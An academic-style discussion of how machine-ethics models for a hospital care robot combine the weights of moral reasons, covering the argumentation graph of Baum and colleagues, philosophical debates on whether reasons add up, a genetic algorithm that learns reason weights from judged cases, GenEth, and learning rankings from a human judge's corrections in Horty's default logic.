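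The conversion is harder with lexicographic weights, because $\mathit{force}$ then has to turn lists into single numbers. Speith's formula finds the first place where any option has a non-zero entry and uses that place for every option. At the patient's door, answering had the strength (0.1, 0) and charging had (0, 0.9), so the formula gives them 0.1 and 0. Speith's description in words mentions only the first non-zero value of the list, and a programmer who took that literally would give charging 0.9 and reverse the priority. Even the formula loses information, because options with (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9) both get 0.1, and the lower-ranked principle can no longer break the tie.

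A more basic problem is that the strengths don't behave like strengths of evidence. If the second layer contained reasons for belief, the natural strengths would be the chances that each action is permissible overall, which are 0.9 for charging and 0.1 for answering. Speith multiplies these chances by relevance. But the importance of saving lives affects what the robot should do, and isn't evidence that answering is permissible. The strengths therefore make more sense as reasons to act, which is how Baum and colleagues described them in the workshop paper.

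Nair's *“Adding Up” Reasons* (2021) discusses Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star's theory that a reason to do something is evidence that you ought to do it. This theory would help at the patient's door, where each principle permits only one option and so requires it, but not when a principle leaves several options open, because evidence that you may do something isn't evidence that you ought to.

Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the robot can give penicillin, fetch a nurse, tidy a cupboard or recharge its battery. A principle with a relevance of 2/3 forbids giving the penicillin and permits everything else. Each of the other three options gets a strength of 2/3, so the patient's allergy becomes a strong reason in the graph to tidy the cupboard.

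This is absurd as a description of anyone's reasons, but it doesn't distort the ranking of the options. A principle that applies either permits an option or forbids it. What an option gains from the first kind of principle and what it misses from the second therefore always add up to the same amount, $K$:

$$\mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi}) = K - \sum_{\psi \text{ forbids } \phi} P(c_\psi \mid \theta) \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi), \qquad K = \sum_{\psi} P(c_\psi \mid \theta) \cdot \mathit{relevance}(\psi).$$

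At the patient's door, $K$ is 0.067 + 0.300 = 0.367. Charging might break the rescue principle, so it loses 0.067 and keeps 0.300. Answering might break the battery principle, so it loses 0.300 and keeps 0.067. $K$ is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one comes first. In the moral part of the graph, the option with the smallest expected breach of the principles therefore comes first.

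The model therefore only has to assume that breaking a principle counts against an option, which is much easier to accept than the claim that permissions favour anything. As long as the robot adds up strengths and compares all its options, the missing edge that marks a prohibition has the same effect as a reason against the option. In the 2018 version, however, an option with no edges drops out of the comparison. Some later models include reasons against an option directly in the graph.

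### Reasons that justify without requiring

A single number may also not be enough to describe a reason. Suppose a stranger is trapped in a burning house. The chance to save a life justifies running in at great risk to yourself, but most people think you are also allowed to stay outside. It seems that you must go in if the reason to do so outweighs the danger, and that you shouldn't if the danger outweighs the reason. The two could be exactly equal, but then a small addition should settle the matter. If the stranger's dog is in the house too, there is slightly more reason to go in, yet you still don't have to go in.

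In *Requiring and justifying* (2003), Joshua Gert uses examples about the rough equality of reasons to argue against giving each reason a single strength. He distinguishes justifying strength, which makes an act acceptable despite what counts against it, from requiring strength, which makes it wrong or irrational to do something else. Saving the stranger has a lot of justifying strength and much less requiring strength. In *Fitting the view into the contemporary debate* (2009), Gert concludes that a rational person need not always act on the stronger of two opposed reasons.

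Gert rejects a view that Tucker (2022), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, calls Single Scale. The view treats reasons like weights on a pair of scales, where whatever pushes one pan down pushes the other up. A reason that brings an act closer to being permissible would therefore always make the alternative less so, and the ratio between the two effects would be the same for every reason.

The graph has this limitation too. Suppose the robot can either tidy up or stay with a lonely patient. The hospital wants keeping the patient company to be a good enough reason not to tidy, but it doesn't want to forbid tidying. A principle with a relevance of 1/3 permits only tidying. If the designers add a principle with a relevance of 2/3 that permits only staying, staying wins by 2/3 to 1/3. If the new principle permits both options, it rules nothing out, so it never applies, and tidying wins by 1/3 to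 0. The designers could make the two options equal by giving both principles the same relevance, but any doubt about whether the patient is lonely would make them unequal again.

The hospital can get what it wants if each option has two kinds of weight, justifying and requiring. An option is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of the alternative. Suppose staying has a justifying weight of 2/3 and a requiring weight of 0, and tidying has 1/3 of each. Staying is permissible because 2/3 is more than 1/3, and tidying is permissible because 1/3 is more than 0, so the robot may do whichever is more useful.

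Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues against the distinction, partly because an attempt to define the two weights in parallel ways fails. The robot's designers could avoid the dispute by writing an exception into the tidying principle, so that it does not apply when a patient is lonely. Both options would then be permissible overall. But the exception would ignore how lonely the patient is and how urgent the tidying is, so the robot would be as free to leave a dangerous spill for a patient who would quite like a chat as for one in despair.

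### One duty or two

Even if breaching a principle counts against an option, two breaches don't necessarily count twice as much. Baum and colleagues leave open whether they do.

On the larger ward, four thirsty patients could together outweigh one who needs resuscitation. Someone who defends adding up permissions might accept that, since four people benefit. Such a result is harder to accept when no more people benefit and the designers have only reworded a rule.

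Suppose there are three ranks of principles, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The robot knows that the patient in room 1 needs resuscitation and that the patient in room 3 is due some medicine. The rescue principle is in the top rank and permits only going to room 1. A principle in the second rank, "give each patient the right dose at the right time", permits only going to room 3. Nothing in the third rank applies. Going to room 1 has a strength of 1/2 and going to room 3 has a strength of 1/3, so the robot goes to room 1.

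Now the designers split the second principle into two of the same rank, one about giving the right dose and one about giving it on time. Going to room 1 breaks both, and each permits only going to room 3. Going to room 3 now has a strength of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is more than 1/2. The moral reasons now favour delivering the medicine while the other patient dies, although nothing on the ward has changed.

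The deontic filter would give the right answer under either wording, because it uses only the highest rank that applies. Speith and Baum and colleagues both warn that nobody can verify that their robot will always try to save a life. They attribute this to cases in which the emergency is too improbable to outweigh something likelier. But in this example the emergency is certain, and the graph, which was supposed to extend the filter to situations of uncertainty, still contradicts it.

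Designers can rule out such contradictions by giving each principle more weight than all lower-ranked principles put together:

$$\mathit{relevance}(\psi) > \sum_{\psi' :\, [\psi] \succ [\psi']} \mathit{relevance}(\psi').$$

When every fact is known, an option that passes the filter breaks only lower-ranked principles, if any. Every other option breaks at least one of the top-ranked principles that apply, and that breach now outweighs all the lower ones together. With one principle in the third rank, two in the second and one in the first, weights of 1, 2 and 6 respectively are enough, since 6 is more than 2 + 2 + 1. Going to room 1 then wins by 6 to 4.

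If no remaining option satisfies every principle of a rank, the hard deontic filter stops, whereas the sum of these weights still favours the option that breaks the fewest of those principles.

The disadvantage is that the weights depend on the whole list. If the designers split the second rank again, into three principles, going to room 3 also scores 6, and the rescue principle needs a new weight of at least 8. Someone would have to check the weights after every rule change. Under uncertainty, the steeper weights also make the robot put a possible emergency ahead of everything else at a lower probability.

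### When strengths add up

Philosophers disagree about whether reasons work like weights on a scale. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) describes the moral status of an act as a function of several factors. If someone is drowning and the only boat belongs to somebody else, the factors include the life at stake and the owner's right. It may also matter that the drowning person is your wife. Addition is only one way to combine such factors.

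Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticises a common style of argument that assumes moral factors add up. Philosophers compare two cases that differ in only one respect, such as whether somebody kills a person or lets that person die. If the two acts seem equally bad, they conclude that the difference never matters in itself. This follows only if a factor makes the same contribution in every case, which it may not. For example, cutting a person open is normally a serious wrong that takes a great deal to outweigh, but if the person has agreed to an operation, there is no such wrong to outweigh.

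The warning applies to anyone who has to set the robot's weights. They would naturally find a principle's relevance by comparing two situations that differ only in whether the principle applies, and then use the result everywhere. The dissertation's model requires using the same result everywhere, because a principle's relevance in it doesn't depend on which other principles apply.

Defenders of addition usually say that it works under certain conditions. In an example from Nair, you have to pay a $25 toll to cross a bridge to a cinema and a restaurant. Neither would be worth the toll alone, but the two together are. If the only showing of the film clashes with the only sitting at the restaurant, however, you can't go to both, so the reason to eat there adds nothing to the reason to see the film.

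The graph represents these situations in the same way. Suppose the patient in room 3 wants water and the room also needs tidying, but the robot has only enough energy for one task. If a separate principle covers each task and both permit only going to room 3, the robot adds up two strengths in favor of the trip, even though it can do only one of the tasks.

Two reasons can cancel each other. Nair quotes a medical example from John Horty, whose logic of reasons Baum and colleagues used in 2024. Two symptoms each suggest a different disease, and the same drug treats both, so each symptom is a reason to give the drug. Together, however, the symptoms suggest a third disease, for which the drug is wrong. This breaks the one condition that Speith considers essential for combining reasons, namely that two reasons for the same conclusion should support it at least as well as one does. The graph still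 handles the example correctly, because the robot uses the symptoms to work out the probabilities of the cases rather than treating them as separate reasons, and the principles apply to complete cases.

For evidence, Nair can state exactly when strengths add up. One way to measure the strength of evidence $E$ for a hypothesis $H$ is

$$l(H, E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)},$$

which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a nurse's report is four times as likely if a patient needs resuscitation as it is if the patient doesn't. With logarithms to base 2, its strength is 2. If a second nurse makes an equally reliable report independently, the two reports together are 16 times as likely in an emergency, and their strength is 2 + 2 = 4. If the second nurse only repeats what the first one said, the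 strength stays at 2. The independence has to hold both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

Splitting the medicine principle in two is double counting, like treating a nurse who repeats a colleague as a separate source. But the formula for evidence doesn't apply directly to reasons for action, because if one fact is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first. Reasons for action don't always work this way. A promise to help a friend move house is a reason to help, but helping isn't a reason for having promised.

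Nair therefore turns to Itai Sher, whose model resembles decision theory. Sher shows how to define probabilities and utilities in terms of the weights of reasons, which gives a precise account of how reasons for action combine. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood reaches a theory of the same general kind by adapting a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, though Nair thinks Wedgwood's theory reduces reasons to values.

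Nair concedes that an approach like Sher's assumes, so far without justification, that reasons have numerical strengths. The graph makes the same assumption when it turns a ranking into relevance. But Nair also points out that existing non-numerical theories, including several from formal argumentation, can establish only that the cinema and the restaurant together are a better reason than either alone, not that they are good enough to justify paying the toll.

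### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling makes the most direct argument against addition in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, arguing that an additive model can't represent both of two kinds of situation. In the first, either of two facts is enough to settle what you should do. For example, if you still need baked beans and a purple scarf, you should go into a shop if it sells either one. In the second, only the two facts together are enough. For example, you might want a plant only if it needs little watering and also flowers in summer.

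The version of the argument closest to the graph assumes that a fact contributes nothing when it is absent, just as a principle contributes nothing when it doesn't apply. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the two facts, and suppose you should act exactly when the total is above 0. Any two positive weights can represent the shop. For the plant, neither fact is enough alone, so $w_1 \leq 0$ and $w_2 \leq 0$. But the two are enough together, so $w_1 + w_2 > 0$, which is impossible if neither weight is positive.

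In Keeling's main version, the absence of a fact counts against the act as much as its presence counts in favour. If only one of the facts is present, the total is $w_1 - w_2$ or $w_2 - w_1$, depending on which. These can't both be positive or both be negative, so treating the two situations alike requires equal weights, which make both totals 0, and a rule for whether to act on a tie. Acting on a tie gives the right result for the shop and the wrong one for the plant, and refusing to act does the opposite.

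An obvious reply is that something must count against buying the plant, such as its price. Keeling considers adding a fixed amount to the total, which would represent both kinds of situation. He objects that the amount would have to be negative for the plant and positive for the shop, and that nothing in ordinary deliberation seems to correspond to it. But the toll on Nair's bridge does correspond to such an amount. Keeling's argument is about situations in which all the other considerations balance exactly. If the plant were free and you had plenty of room for it, summer flowers alone would seem to be a good enough reason to take it.

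The graph always weighs one option against another. The two medicine principles, for example, have a relevance of 1/3 each. Together they outweigh an option with a strength of 1/2, but neither does so alone. Either one alone outweighs an option with a strength of 1/6. The same weights therefore produce both patterns.

Keeling has a harder pair of examples. A witness who is asked to affirm that two defendants entered a bank should do so only after seeing both of them enter. If the question is whether at least one of them entered, seeing either is enough. The facts that matter are the same in both examples, and nothing about the rival option explains the difference. A designer could represent the examples by putting "both" or "at least one" into the condition of a single principle. This works, but the facts are then combined by the condition rather than by addition. The dilemma therefore shows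 that much of the moral reasoning consists of deciding which facts belong together in one principle, and the model has no rule for that. It doesn't show that the graph gives wrong answers.

### Alternatives to adding everything

The robot could score each option by its strongest single reason instead of adding up the reasons for it. In the medicine example, going to room 1 then scores 1/2 and going to room 3 scores 1/3, no matter how the designers divide the medicine principle. For each principle, the robot has to add up the probabilities of the cases where it applies before comparing principles, since otherwise dividing the cases more finely would weaken the reasons.

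However, comparing options by their best reasons ignores what is wrong with them. Suppose a top-ranked principle permits both giving medicine and fetching a nurse, while a second-ranked one permits only fetching a nurse. Both options have a best reason of strength 1/2, so they tie, although only giving medicine breaks a principle. It would be better to compare each option's worst breach, which is 1/3 for giving medicine and 0 for fetching a nurse. Adding strengths gives the same ranking whether we count supports or breaches, but taking only the strongest one does not.

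Another approach keeps addition but merges principles that overlap. *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, by Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar, defends the balancing of reasons by distinguishing derivative reasons from "load-bearing" ones. Only the load-bearing reasons contribute weight that doesn't overlap. An example of the difference, from Sher, is a treatment that will prolong your life by at least one year and also by at least two. Adding the weights of these two facts would count the first year twice.

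The robot's designers could group overlapping principles and count each group only once per case. Suppose a fever and a racing pulse are both signs of the same infection, and each has its own principle requiring the robot to fetch a nurse. The probability of a fever is 0.5, the probability of a racing pulse is 0.4, and the two are independent. With a relevance of 1/3, adding them separately gives (0.5 + 0.4) × 1/3 = 0.300. The probability of at least one sign is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the group should contribute only 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.233. The separate sum is higher because it double-counts the 0.2 probability that both signs are present.

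Grouping still lets separate duties add up, as the cinema and the restaurant do, but somebody has to decide which duties are separate. The two medicine principles are partly separate, because a robot that gives the right dose an hour late breaks only one of them. They overlap when the robot gives no medicine, since it then breaks both principles but the patient misses only one dose. A hospital could work through a short list of principles this way, asking what the patient would lose in each case, but doing so for thousands would be laborious.

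The last repair is to apply the deontic filter within each case. The robot works out which options are permissible overall in that case and supports only those. The strength of the support is the probability of the case times the relevance of the highest rank that applies. If the robot knows all the facts, this method gives the same result as the filter, and the number of principles in a rank makes no difference.

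It has the strange side effect, however, that a fact unrelated to either of two options can decide between them. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, a second-ranked principle permits only fetching a nurse, and in the second, another permits only charging. With a relevance of 1/3, the options tie at 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167. Now suppose that in the first case the patient is also allergic to penicillin, and a top-ranked principle with a relevance of 1/2 forbids giving penicillin. The top rank permits both fetching a nurse and charging, so each gets 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 from the first case, and the second-ranked principle no longer counts there. Charging still gets 0.167 from the second case, so it now wins by 0.417 to 0.25.

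Counting breaches instead of permissions avoids this. In each case, the robot could charge an option only for the most important principle that it breaks:

$$\mathit{breach}(\phi) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega_\theta} P(\omega \mid \theta) \cdot \max_{\psi \text{ forbids } \phi \text{ in } \omega} \mathit{relevance}(\psi),$$

where the maximum is 0 if the option breaks nothing. The option with the lowest total is morally best. The allergy now has no effect on the choice between fetching a nurse and charging, because neither option breaks the penicillin principle. Dividing a principle into several of the same rank has no effect either, and nor does dividing a case into several. When every fact is known, the rule selects exactly the options that the hard deontic filter keeps, provided that higher ranks have strictly more weight. At the patient's door it gives the same ranking as addition, with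 0.067 for charging and 0.300 for answering.

For a hospital that wants its ranking to hold whenever the facts are clear, this rule seems better than adding everything. But it prevents lesser duties from adding up within a case, so leaving four patients thirsty is no worse than leaving one thirsty. Contractualists who refuse to add up different people's claims would welcome that result, but the nurses probably would not. The rule also does slightly worse than addition with Jill's three drugs. The safe drug always fails to cure completely, which counts 1/3 against it. A risky drug has an even chance of killing the patient, which counts 0.5 × 2/3, also 1/3, against it. Addition avoided this tie only by counting the patient's death against the risky drug twice, once as a killing and once as a failure to cure. Under the new rule, Jill's robot chooses the safe drug only if the principle against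 killing has more than twice the relevance of the principle about complete cures.

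## Reasons for and against, with weights learned from judged cases

Whichever rule the designers use to combine the weights, they still have to choose the weights themselves. Instead of guessing, they could collect cases in which people agree on the right answer and have a program search for weights that produce those answers. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit at the University of Luxembourg tried this with a different kind of graph in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024).

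Their graph contains only reasons for and against options, without principles or permitted sets. Each reason consists of a fact, the option it bears on, a default weight of zero or more, and a sign that marks it as for or against. A patient's allergy is therefore a reason against giving penicillin and has no bearing on tidying a cupboard, whereas in the graph of Baum, Hermanns and Speith the allergy supported every option except giving penicillin. The model has no probabilities because it assumes that all the relevant facts are known.

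In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your niece is sitting next to you and looks hungry, but earlier today she stole a toy from another child, and it would be unfair to reward her for that. You can either eat the cake or give it to her. The weights are invented:

| Fact | Bears on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | for eating | 2 |
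| You would enjoy it | for eating | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | for giving | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | for giving | 2 |
| She stole a toy | against giving | 3 |

If $f(\delta)$ is the final weight of a reason $\delta$, the net weight of an option $o$ is

$$M_o = \sum_{\delta \text{ for } o} f(\delta) - \sum_{\delta \text{ against } o} f(\delta).$$

An option is permissible if no other option has a higher net weight. Eating has a net weight of 2 + 2 = 4 and giving has 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat the cake.

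### Facts that change the weight of a reason

Now suppose your niece sincerely regrets the theft and your mother releases you from the promise. Both facts change how much other reasons weigh, but neither is itself a reason for or against any option on the menu. The regret is an attenuator with a weight of 2, so it makes another reason weigh less. The release is an undercutter, so it removes the promise's weight entirely. The model also has amplifiers, which make a reason weigh more.

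Other facts can modify these in turn. If your mother released you only because you lied to her, the lie undercuts the release and the promise counts again. Alcaraz and colleagues exclude loops, so one pass through the graph is enough.

They compare four ways of calculating a final weight from the default weight $w(\delta)$. In all four, a factor $u(\delta)$ is 0 if an undercutter with any positive weight applies to the reason and 1 otherwise. The additive function is

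$$f(\delta) = u(\delta) \cdot \max\Big(0,\; w(\delta) + \sum_{a \text{ amplifies } \delta} f(a) - \sum_{a \text{ attenuates } \delta} f(a)\Big),$$

and the multiplicative function is

$$f(\delta) = u(\delta) \cdot w(\delta) \cdot \frac{\prod_{a \text{ amplifies } \delta} (1 + f(a))}{\prod_{a \text{ attenuates } \delta} (1 + f(a))}.$$

The two mixed functions add up the amplifiers to get $S^+$ and the attenuators to get $S^-$, and then scale the default weight. One multiplies the weight by $(1 + S^+)/(1 + S^-)$. The other multiplies it by $1 + S^+ - S^-$ if $S^+ \ge S^-$, and otherwise divides it by $1 + S^- - S^+$.

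With the additive function, the regret reduces the weight of the theft to 3 − 2 = 1. Each of the other functions gives 3/(1 + 2) = 1. The promise now has a weight of 0, so eating has a net weight of 2 and giving has 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. You should therefore give her the cake, whichever function you use.

The functions give different results when there are more modifiers. If your niece has also returned the toy, and this is a second attenuator with a weight of 2, the theft weighs 0 under addition, 0.33 under multiplication and 0.6 under both mixed functions. Only addition lets attenuators reduce a reason's weight to zero. Undercutters work at full strength as long as they have any weight at all, so, oddly, none of the functions can represent a promise that only half binds you. If your mother releases you so grudgingly that you wonder whether she means it, your doubt makes no difference under the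 multiplicative and mixed functions, because it can never reduce the weight of the release to zero. Under addition, enough doubt cancels the release and restores the whole promise.

Modifiers still answer Kagan's worry that a moral factor can count differently from case to case. For example, a patient's consent to an operation undercuts the reason against cutting. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) defends the weighing of reasons from this sort of worry about context. Alcaraz and colleagues adopt the same position, that every reason has a default weight and some further fact explains any departure from it.

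A reason for an option can't become a reason against it, because weights never fall below zero. But one fact can appear in the graph more than once. When the patient asks for water before an operation, the operation undercuts the request as a reason to bring water and is also a separate reason against bringing it. Particularists would still object that nobody could complete the graph.

### No room for more than duty

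Under the rule for net weights, an option is permissible only if no other option has a higher net weight. In the case of the burning house, the rule therefore forbids one of the two options, saving the stranger or staying outside, unless their net weights are exactly equal, which rarely happens when weights have decimal places. The model leaves no room for supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty.

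Members of the same group have worked on this gap. In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit develop a logic in which some reasons justify an act without requiring it. They apply it to Horton's All or Nothing Problem, a puzzle about a rescuer who may stay out of danger but apparently may not go in and save one person when saving two would be no more dangerous. Streit's doctoral dissertation, *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (2024), covers both this kind of logic and the learning model, but in separate parts.

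In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) build the distinction between justifying and requiring weight into a graph, using a theory from a 2025 book by Tucker. An option is permissible if, in every pairwise comparison, its justifying weight is at least as great as the other option's requiring weight.

In Tucker's example, a child is stuck in a burning building. You can save the child and be severely burned, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch.

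| Comparison | Weights that matter | Permissible in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Saving or watching | saving justifies 100 and requires 100; watching justifies 500 and requires 0 | both |
| Saving or the café | saving justifies 100 and requires 100; the café justifies 525 and requires 25 | both |
| The café or watching | the café requires 25; watching justifies 0 | only the café |

The 500 comes from avoiding the burns, which doesn't favor watching over going to the café, because you would avoid them either way. You may therefore save the child or meet your friend, but you may not just watch. If each reason had only one weight (500 for avoiding burns, 100 for saving the child and 25 for keeping the promise), going to the café would have the highest total, 525, and saving the child would be forbidden.

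A robot has no comparable claim to stay out of a fire, so its designers care less about heroism than about the freedom to choose. If several options are permissible, the robot can take the most useful one, as the hospital wanted when a patient was lonely and the room was untidy.

Yu and colleagues also suggest using the moral weights to choose among permissible options. Each option's margin is its justifying weight minus the other option's requiring weight, and the option with the larger margin wins. In their example, a judge must give custody of a child to one parent. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, while the better schools near the mother's home have weights of 6 and 2. Both choices are permissible, but the father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody. In the fire, the margin is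 525 − 100 = 425 for going to the café and 100 − 25 = 75 for saving the child, so an agent that followed the rule would always go to the café. The rule seems reasonable for a judge with no personal stake, but not where most of the justifying weight comes from self-interest.

### Searching for the weights

The learning method applies to the simpler model, which has one weight per reason. Someone first has to draw an unweighted master graph of all the reasons and modifiers that can arise in some area, such as a hospital ward. Each judged case consists of the parts of this graph present in one situation and the options that people consider permissible there.

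Alcaraz and colleagues then use a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It works with ten complete lists of weights, each weight lying between 0 and 5:

1. Set every weight in every list to 2.5.
2. Score each list by the number of judged cases in which its weights yield exactly the right set of permissible options.
3. Keep the lists that score well.
4. Replace 40% of the lists with new ones. To make two new lists, cut two old ones at the same point and swap the ends.
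5. Change one randomly chosen weight in each new list to a random value between 0 and 5.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 100 rounds or when a list gets every case right.

All the lists start the same, so swapping their ends changes nothing, and the first improvements must come from the random changes. Later, swapping can combine a good weight for one reason with a good weight for another.

The search finds weights that fit the verdicts, but they may not be the weights anyone had in mind. Suppose the promise and the niece's hunger are the only relevant facts, and people agree that you should give her the cake. This shows only that hunger outweighs the promise. Hunger could weigh 3 and the promise 2, or hunger 5 and the promise 0.1. More cases narrow the range, but doubling every weight never changes a verdict under the additive function.

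The ratio between two weights matters a great deal once the care robot multiplies them by probabilities, so its designers would need verdicts about uncertain situations. Suppose the hospital's staff agree that, going by the moral reasons alone, the robot at the patient's door should answer if the chance of a resuscitation is 10% and should recharge if it is 5%. The rescue principle must then count between 9 and 19 times as much as the battery principle. Two such verdicts narrow down the right relevance more than the ranking does, and the staff can reach them without thinking about weights.

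### Four experiments on invented cases

In the experiments, a program rather than a human judged the cases. It generated a random master graph with random weights and five options, drew 500 cases from the graph, and used the weights to work out which options were permissible in each. The weights were then hidden from the algorithm, which learned from 200 of the cases and was tested on the other 300.

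The first experiment used the additive function and varied the number of considerations (reasons and modifiers) from 5 to 100. The learned weights gave the right answer in roughly 90% of the test cases with 50 considerations, and in well over 80% with 100. A graph with 50 reasons and no modifiers allows $2^{50}$ cases, about a thousand trillion, so the 200 training cases are a tiny sample. But the algorithm only has to find 50 numbers, and one case can provide evidence about several of them. With 100 considerations, it has only two cases per number, which may be why accuracy drops.

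The other experiments varied the weight function, added errors to the training cases and left out the learning altogether. The trained runs in this table used 50 considerations, and the figures are percentages of test cases with the right answer:

| Weight function | Data from the same function | Average over data from all four | 40% of training verdicts randomised | Equal weights, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
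| Additive | 90.3 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| Mixed (ratio) | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Mixed (difference) | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that the additive function may be a poor choice for moral learning and that the others do about equally well. The evidence against addition is weak. It had the lowest score on data generated by addition, but on data from the other three functions it scored between 94.5 and 95.4, as well as the other functions did. Both mixed functions also had their worst results on the additive data, so cases generated by addition seem harder to predict with any function. Averaged over all the data, the four functions are within about half a point of each other, while the reported spread around each score is two to five points. This helps designers, since nobody knows which function is morally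 correct.

In the experiment with errors, each training case had a fixed chance of getting a random set of permissible options instead of the right one. Raising that chance from 10% to 40% made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed above 90%. Alcaraz and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm is fit for real-world data. But random errors are the easiest kind to cope with because they don't push the weights in any particular direction, whereas people's errors often do. If all the nurses who judge the cases underrate patients' wishes, the algorithm will learn to underrate them too, and it will still score well on test cases judged by the same nurses.

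Because the scores were high, Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that much of the accuracy came from the structure of the graph. To test this, they gave every consideration a weight of 2.5, without any learning, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Accuracy was still between 62% and 73%. Choosing one of five options at random would be right only 20% of the time when a single option is permissible.

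The cake example shows how this can happen. If every weight is 2.5 and the function is additive, eating wins 5 to 2.5 at first, and giving wins 5 to 2.5 after the regret and the release. Knowing which facts count for and against each option is enough to get both cases right, without knowing how much each fact counts. Weights are needed when both sides have the same number of reasons, for example when the promise is the only reason on one side and the hunger is the only reason on the other.

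Alcaraz and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of the accuracy to good weights. Judging by their tables, the gain from learning is smaller, at 28.3 points for the additive function, 23.0 for the multiplicative one and 22.1 for each of the mixed ones. Their estimate is closer to the gap between equal weights and a perfect score, which is 27 to 38 points. They also suggest that weights matter less than one might have thought, but this understates the effect of learning. Equal weights give the wrong answer in 27% to 38% of the cases, and learning removes about three-quarters of those mistakes or slightly more.

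These results show that the search works when the verdicts come from a graph of this kind and the algorithm is given that graph. A hospital couldn't be sure of either condition. Its experts would have to draw the graph, and good weights can't make up for something they left out. If they forget that a promise can be released, the case where your niece regrets the theft and your mother releases you from your promise looks identical to the case with only the regret. You should give the cake away in the first case, but the options tie at 4 in the second, so no weights can get both right. The tests on random graphs don't cover this problem, because the algorithm always receives the complete structure.

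The score also counts a mistake about resuscitation the same as a mistake about when to tidy up, so an accuracy of 90% doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are. Designers could give more credit for getting the serious cases right, which would be an easy change to step 2. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the framework isn't ready for real-world use. A sensible next test would be to have several ethicists independently draw the graph for the same ward and see whether they agree.

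### Learning a principle instead of weights

The closest earlier system is GenEth, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. Experts list the ethically relevant features of an area and then judge a set of dilemmas. Each action in a dilemma is represented by a row of whole numbers, usually from −2 to 2, for how far it promotes or violates each feature. In an example from Alcaraz and colleagues, the features are preventing harm to a patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. Action A, scored (1, −1), prevents some harm but slightly violates autonomy. Action B, scored (−1, 2), allows some harm but fully respects the patient's autonomy.

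GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that cover a set of examples, to find a principle that fits the experts' verdicts on such pairs. In this case, the principle might be that a large gain in autonomy justifies a moderate loss in protection from harm. A nurse can read and object to such a principle more easily than a list of 50 weights.

However, GenEth has only a coarse scale and no equivalent of undercutters or attenuators. It also can't learn from contradictory verdicts until someone removes the contradictions. Alcaraz and colleagues consider this a disadvantage, but it might be a benefit in a hospital. If two doctors disagree about whether to override a patient's refusal, it is better for them to find out that they disagree than for an algorithm to pick whatever weights fit the most verdicts.

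### Learning from a correction

Both methods need people to list in advance what matters. The 2024 design by Baum and colleagues can also learn what matters, because the moral judge who corrects the robot also gives a reason. The robot stores what it learns in John Horty's default logic.

A theory in this logic has three parts: a set $\mathcal{W}$ of background facts, a set $\mathcal{D}$ of default rules of the form $X \to Y$, and an ordering $<$ that ranks some rules above others. A rule means that the fact $X$ is a reason to do $Y$. To work out what to do, the robot considers scenarios, which are sets of rules that it might act on. Given a scenario $S$, a rule is

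- triggered if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in $S$;
- conflicted if those facts and conclusions rule out its own conclusion;
- defeated if a triggered rule with a higher rank has a conclusion that is incompatible with its own.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it:

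$$S = \{\delta \in \mathcal{D} \mid \delta \text{ is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated in } S\}.$$

Suppose the care robot has one rule that requires it to answer if a patient needs resuscitation and another that requires it to charge if its battery is low. Both conditions hold, but the robot can't answer and charge at the same time. If neither rule outranks the other, acting on either rule alone is a proper scenario, because the other rule is then conflicted. Acting on both rules isn't proper because they contradict each other, and acting on neither isn't proper because both would then be binding. The robot picks one of the two proper scenarios at random. If the rescue rule ranks higher, it defeats the battery rule, and the only proper scenario is to act on the rescue rule.

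When the judge objects that the robot should have done $Y$ because of $X$, the robot adds the rule $X \to Y$ if it doesn't already have it. It then ranks this rule above every rule it acted on in that scenario. The robot can start with no rules, and one correction can teach it a new reason.

Such learning is fast but crude. Suppose the robot tidies a room instead of keeping a lonely patient company, and the judge objects. From then on, the robot ranks company above tidiness, however urgent the tidying is. Next time, it sits with a patient who would quite like a chat and leaves a dangerous spill on the floor. If the judge says that it should have cleaned up because of the spill, the robot learns a new, higher-ranked rule, which fixes the problem. If the judge says only that the room was untidy, the robot adds a ranking of tidiness above company but keeps the contradictory earlier one, because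 the procedure never deletes rankings. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

Alcaraz and colleagues also object to Horty's logic because a ranking gives no natural way to add reasons up. If a patient's thirst and loneliness are each too weak to outrank a delivery, the two together don't outrank it either. The dispute about adding reasons is partly about whether they should, but a robot that learns only rankings can't represent both answers.

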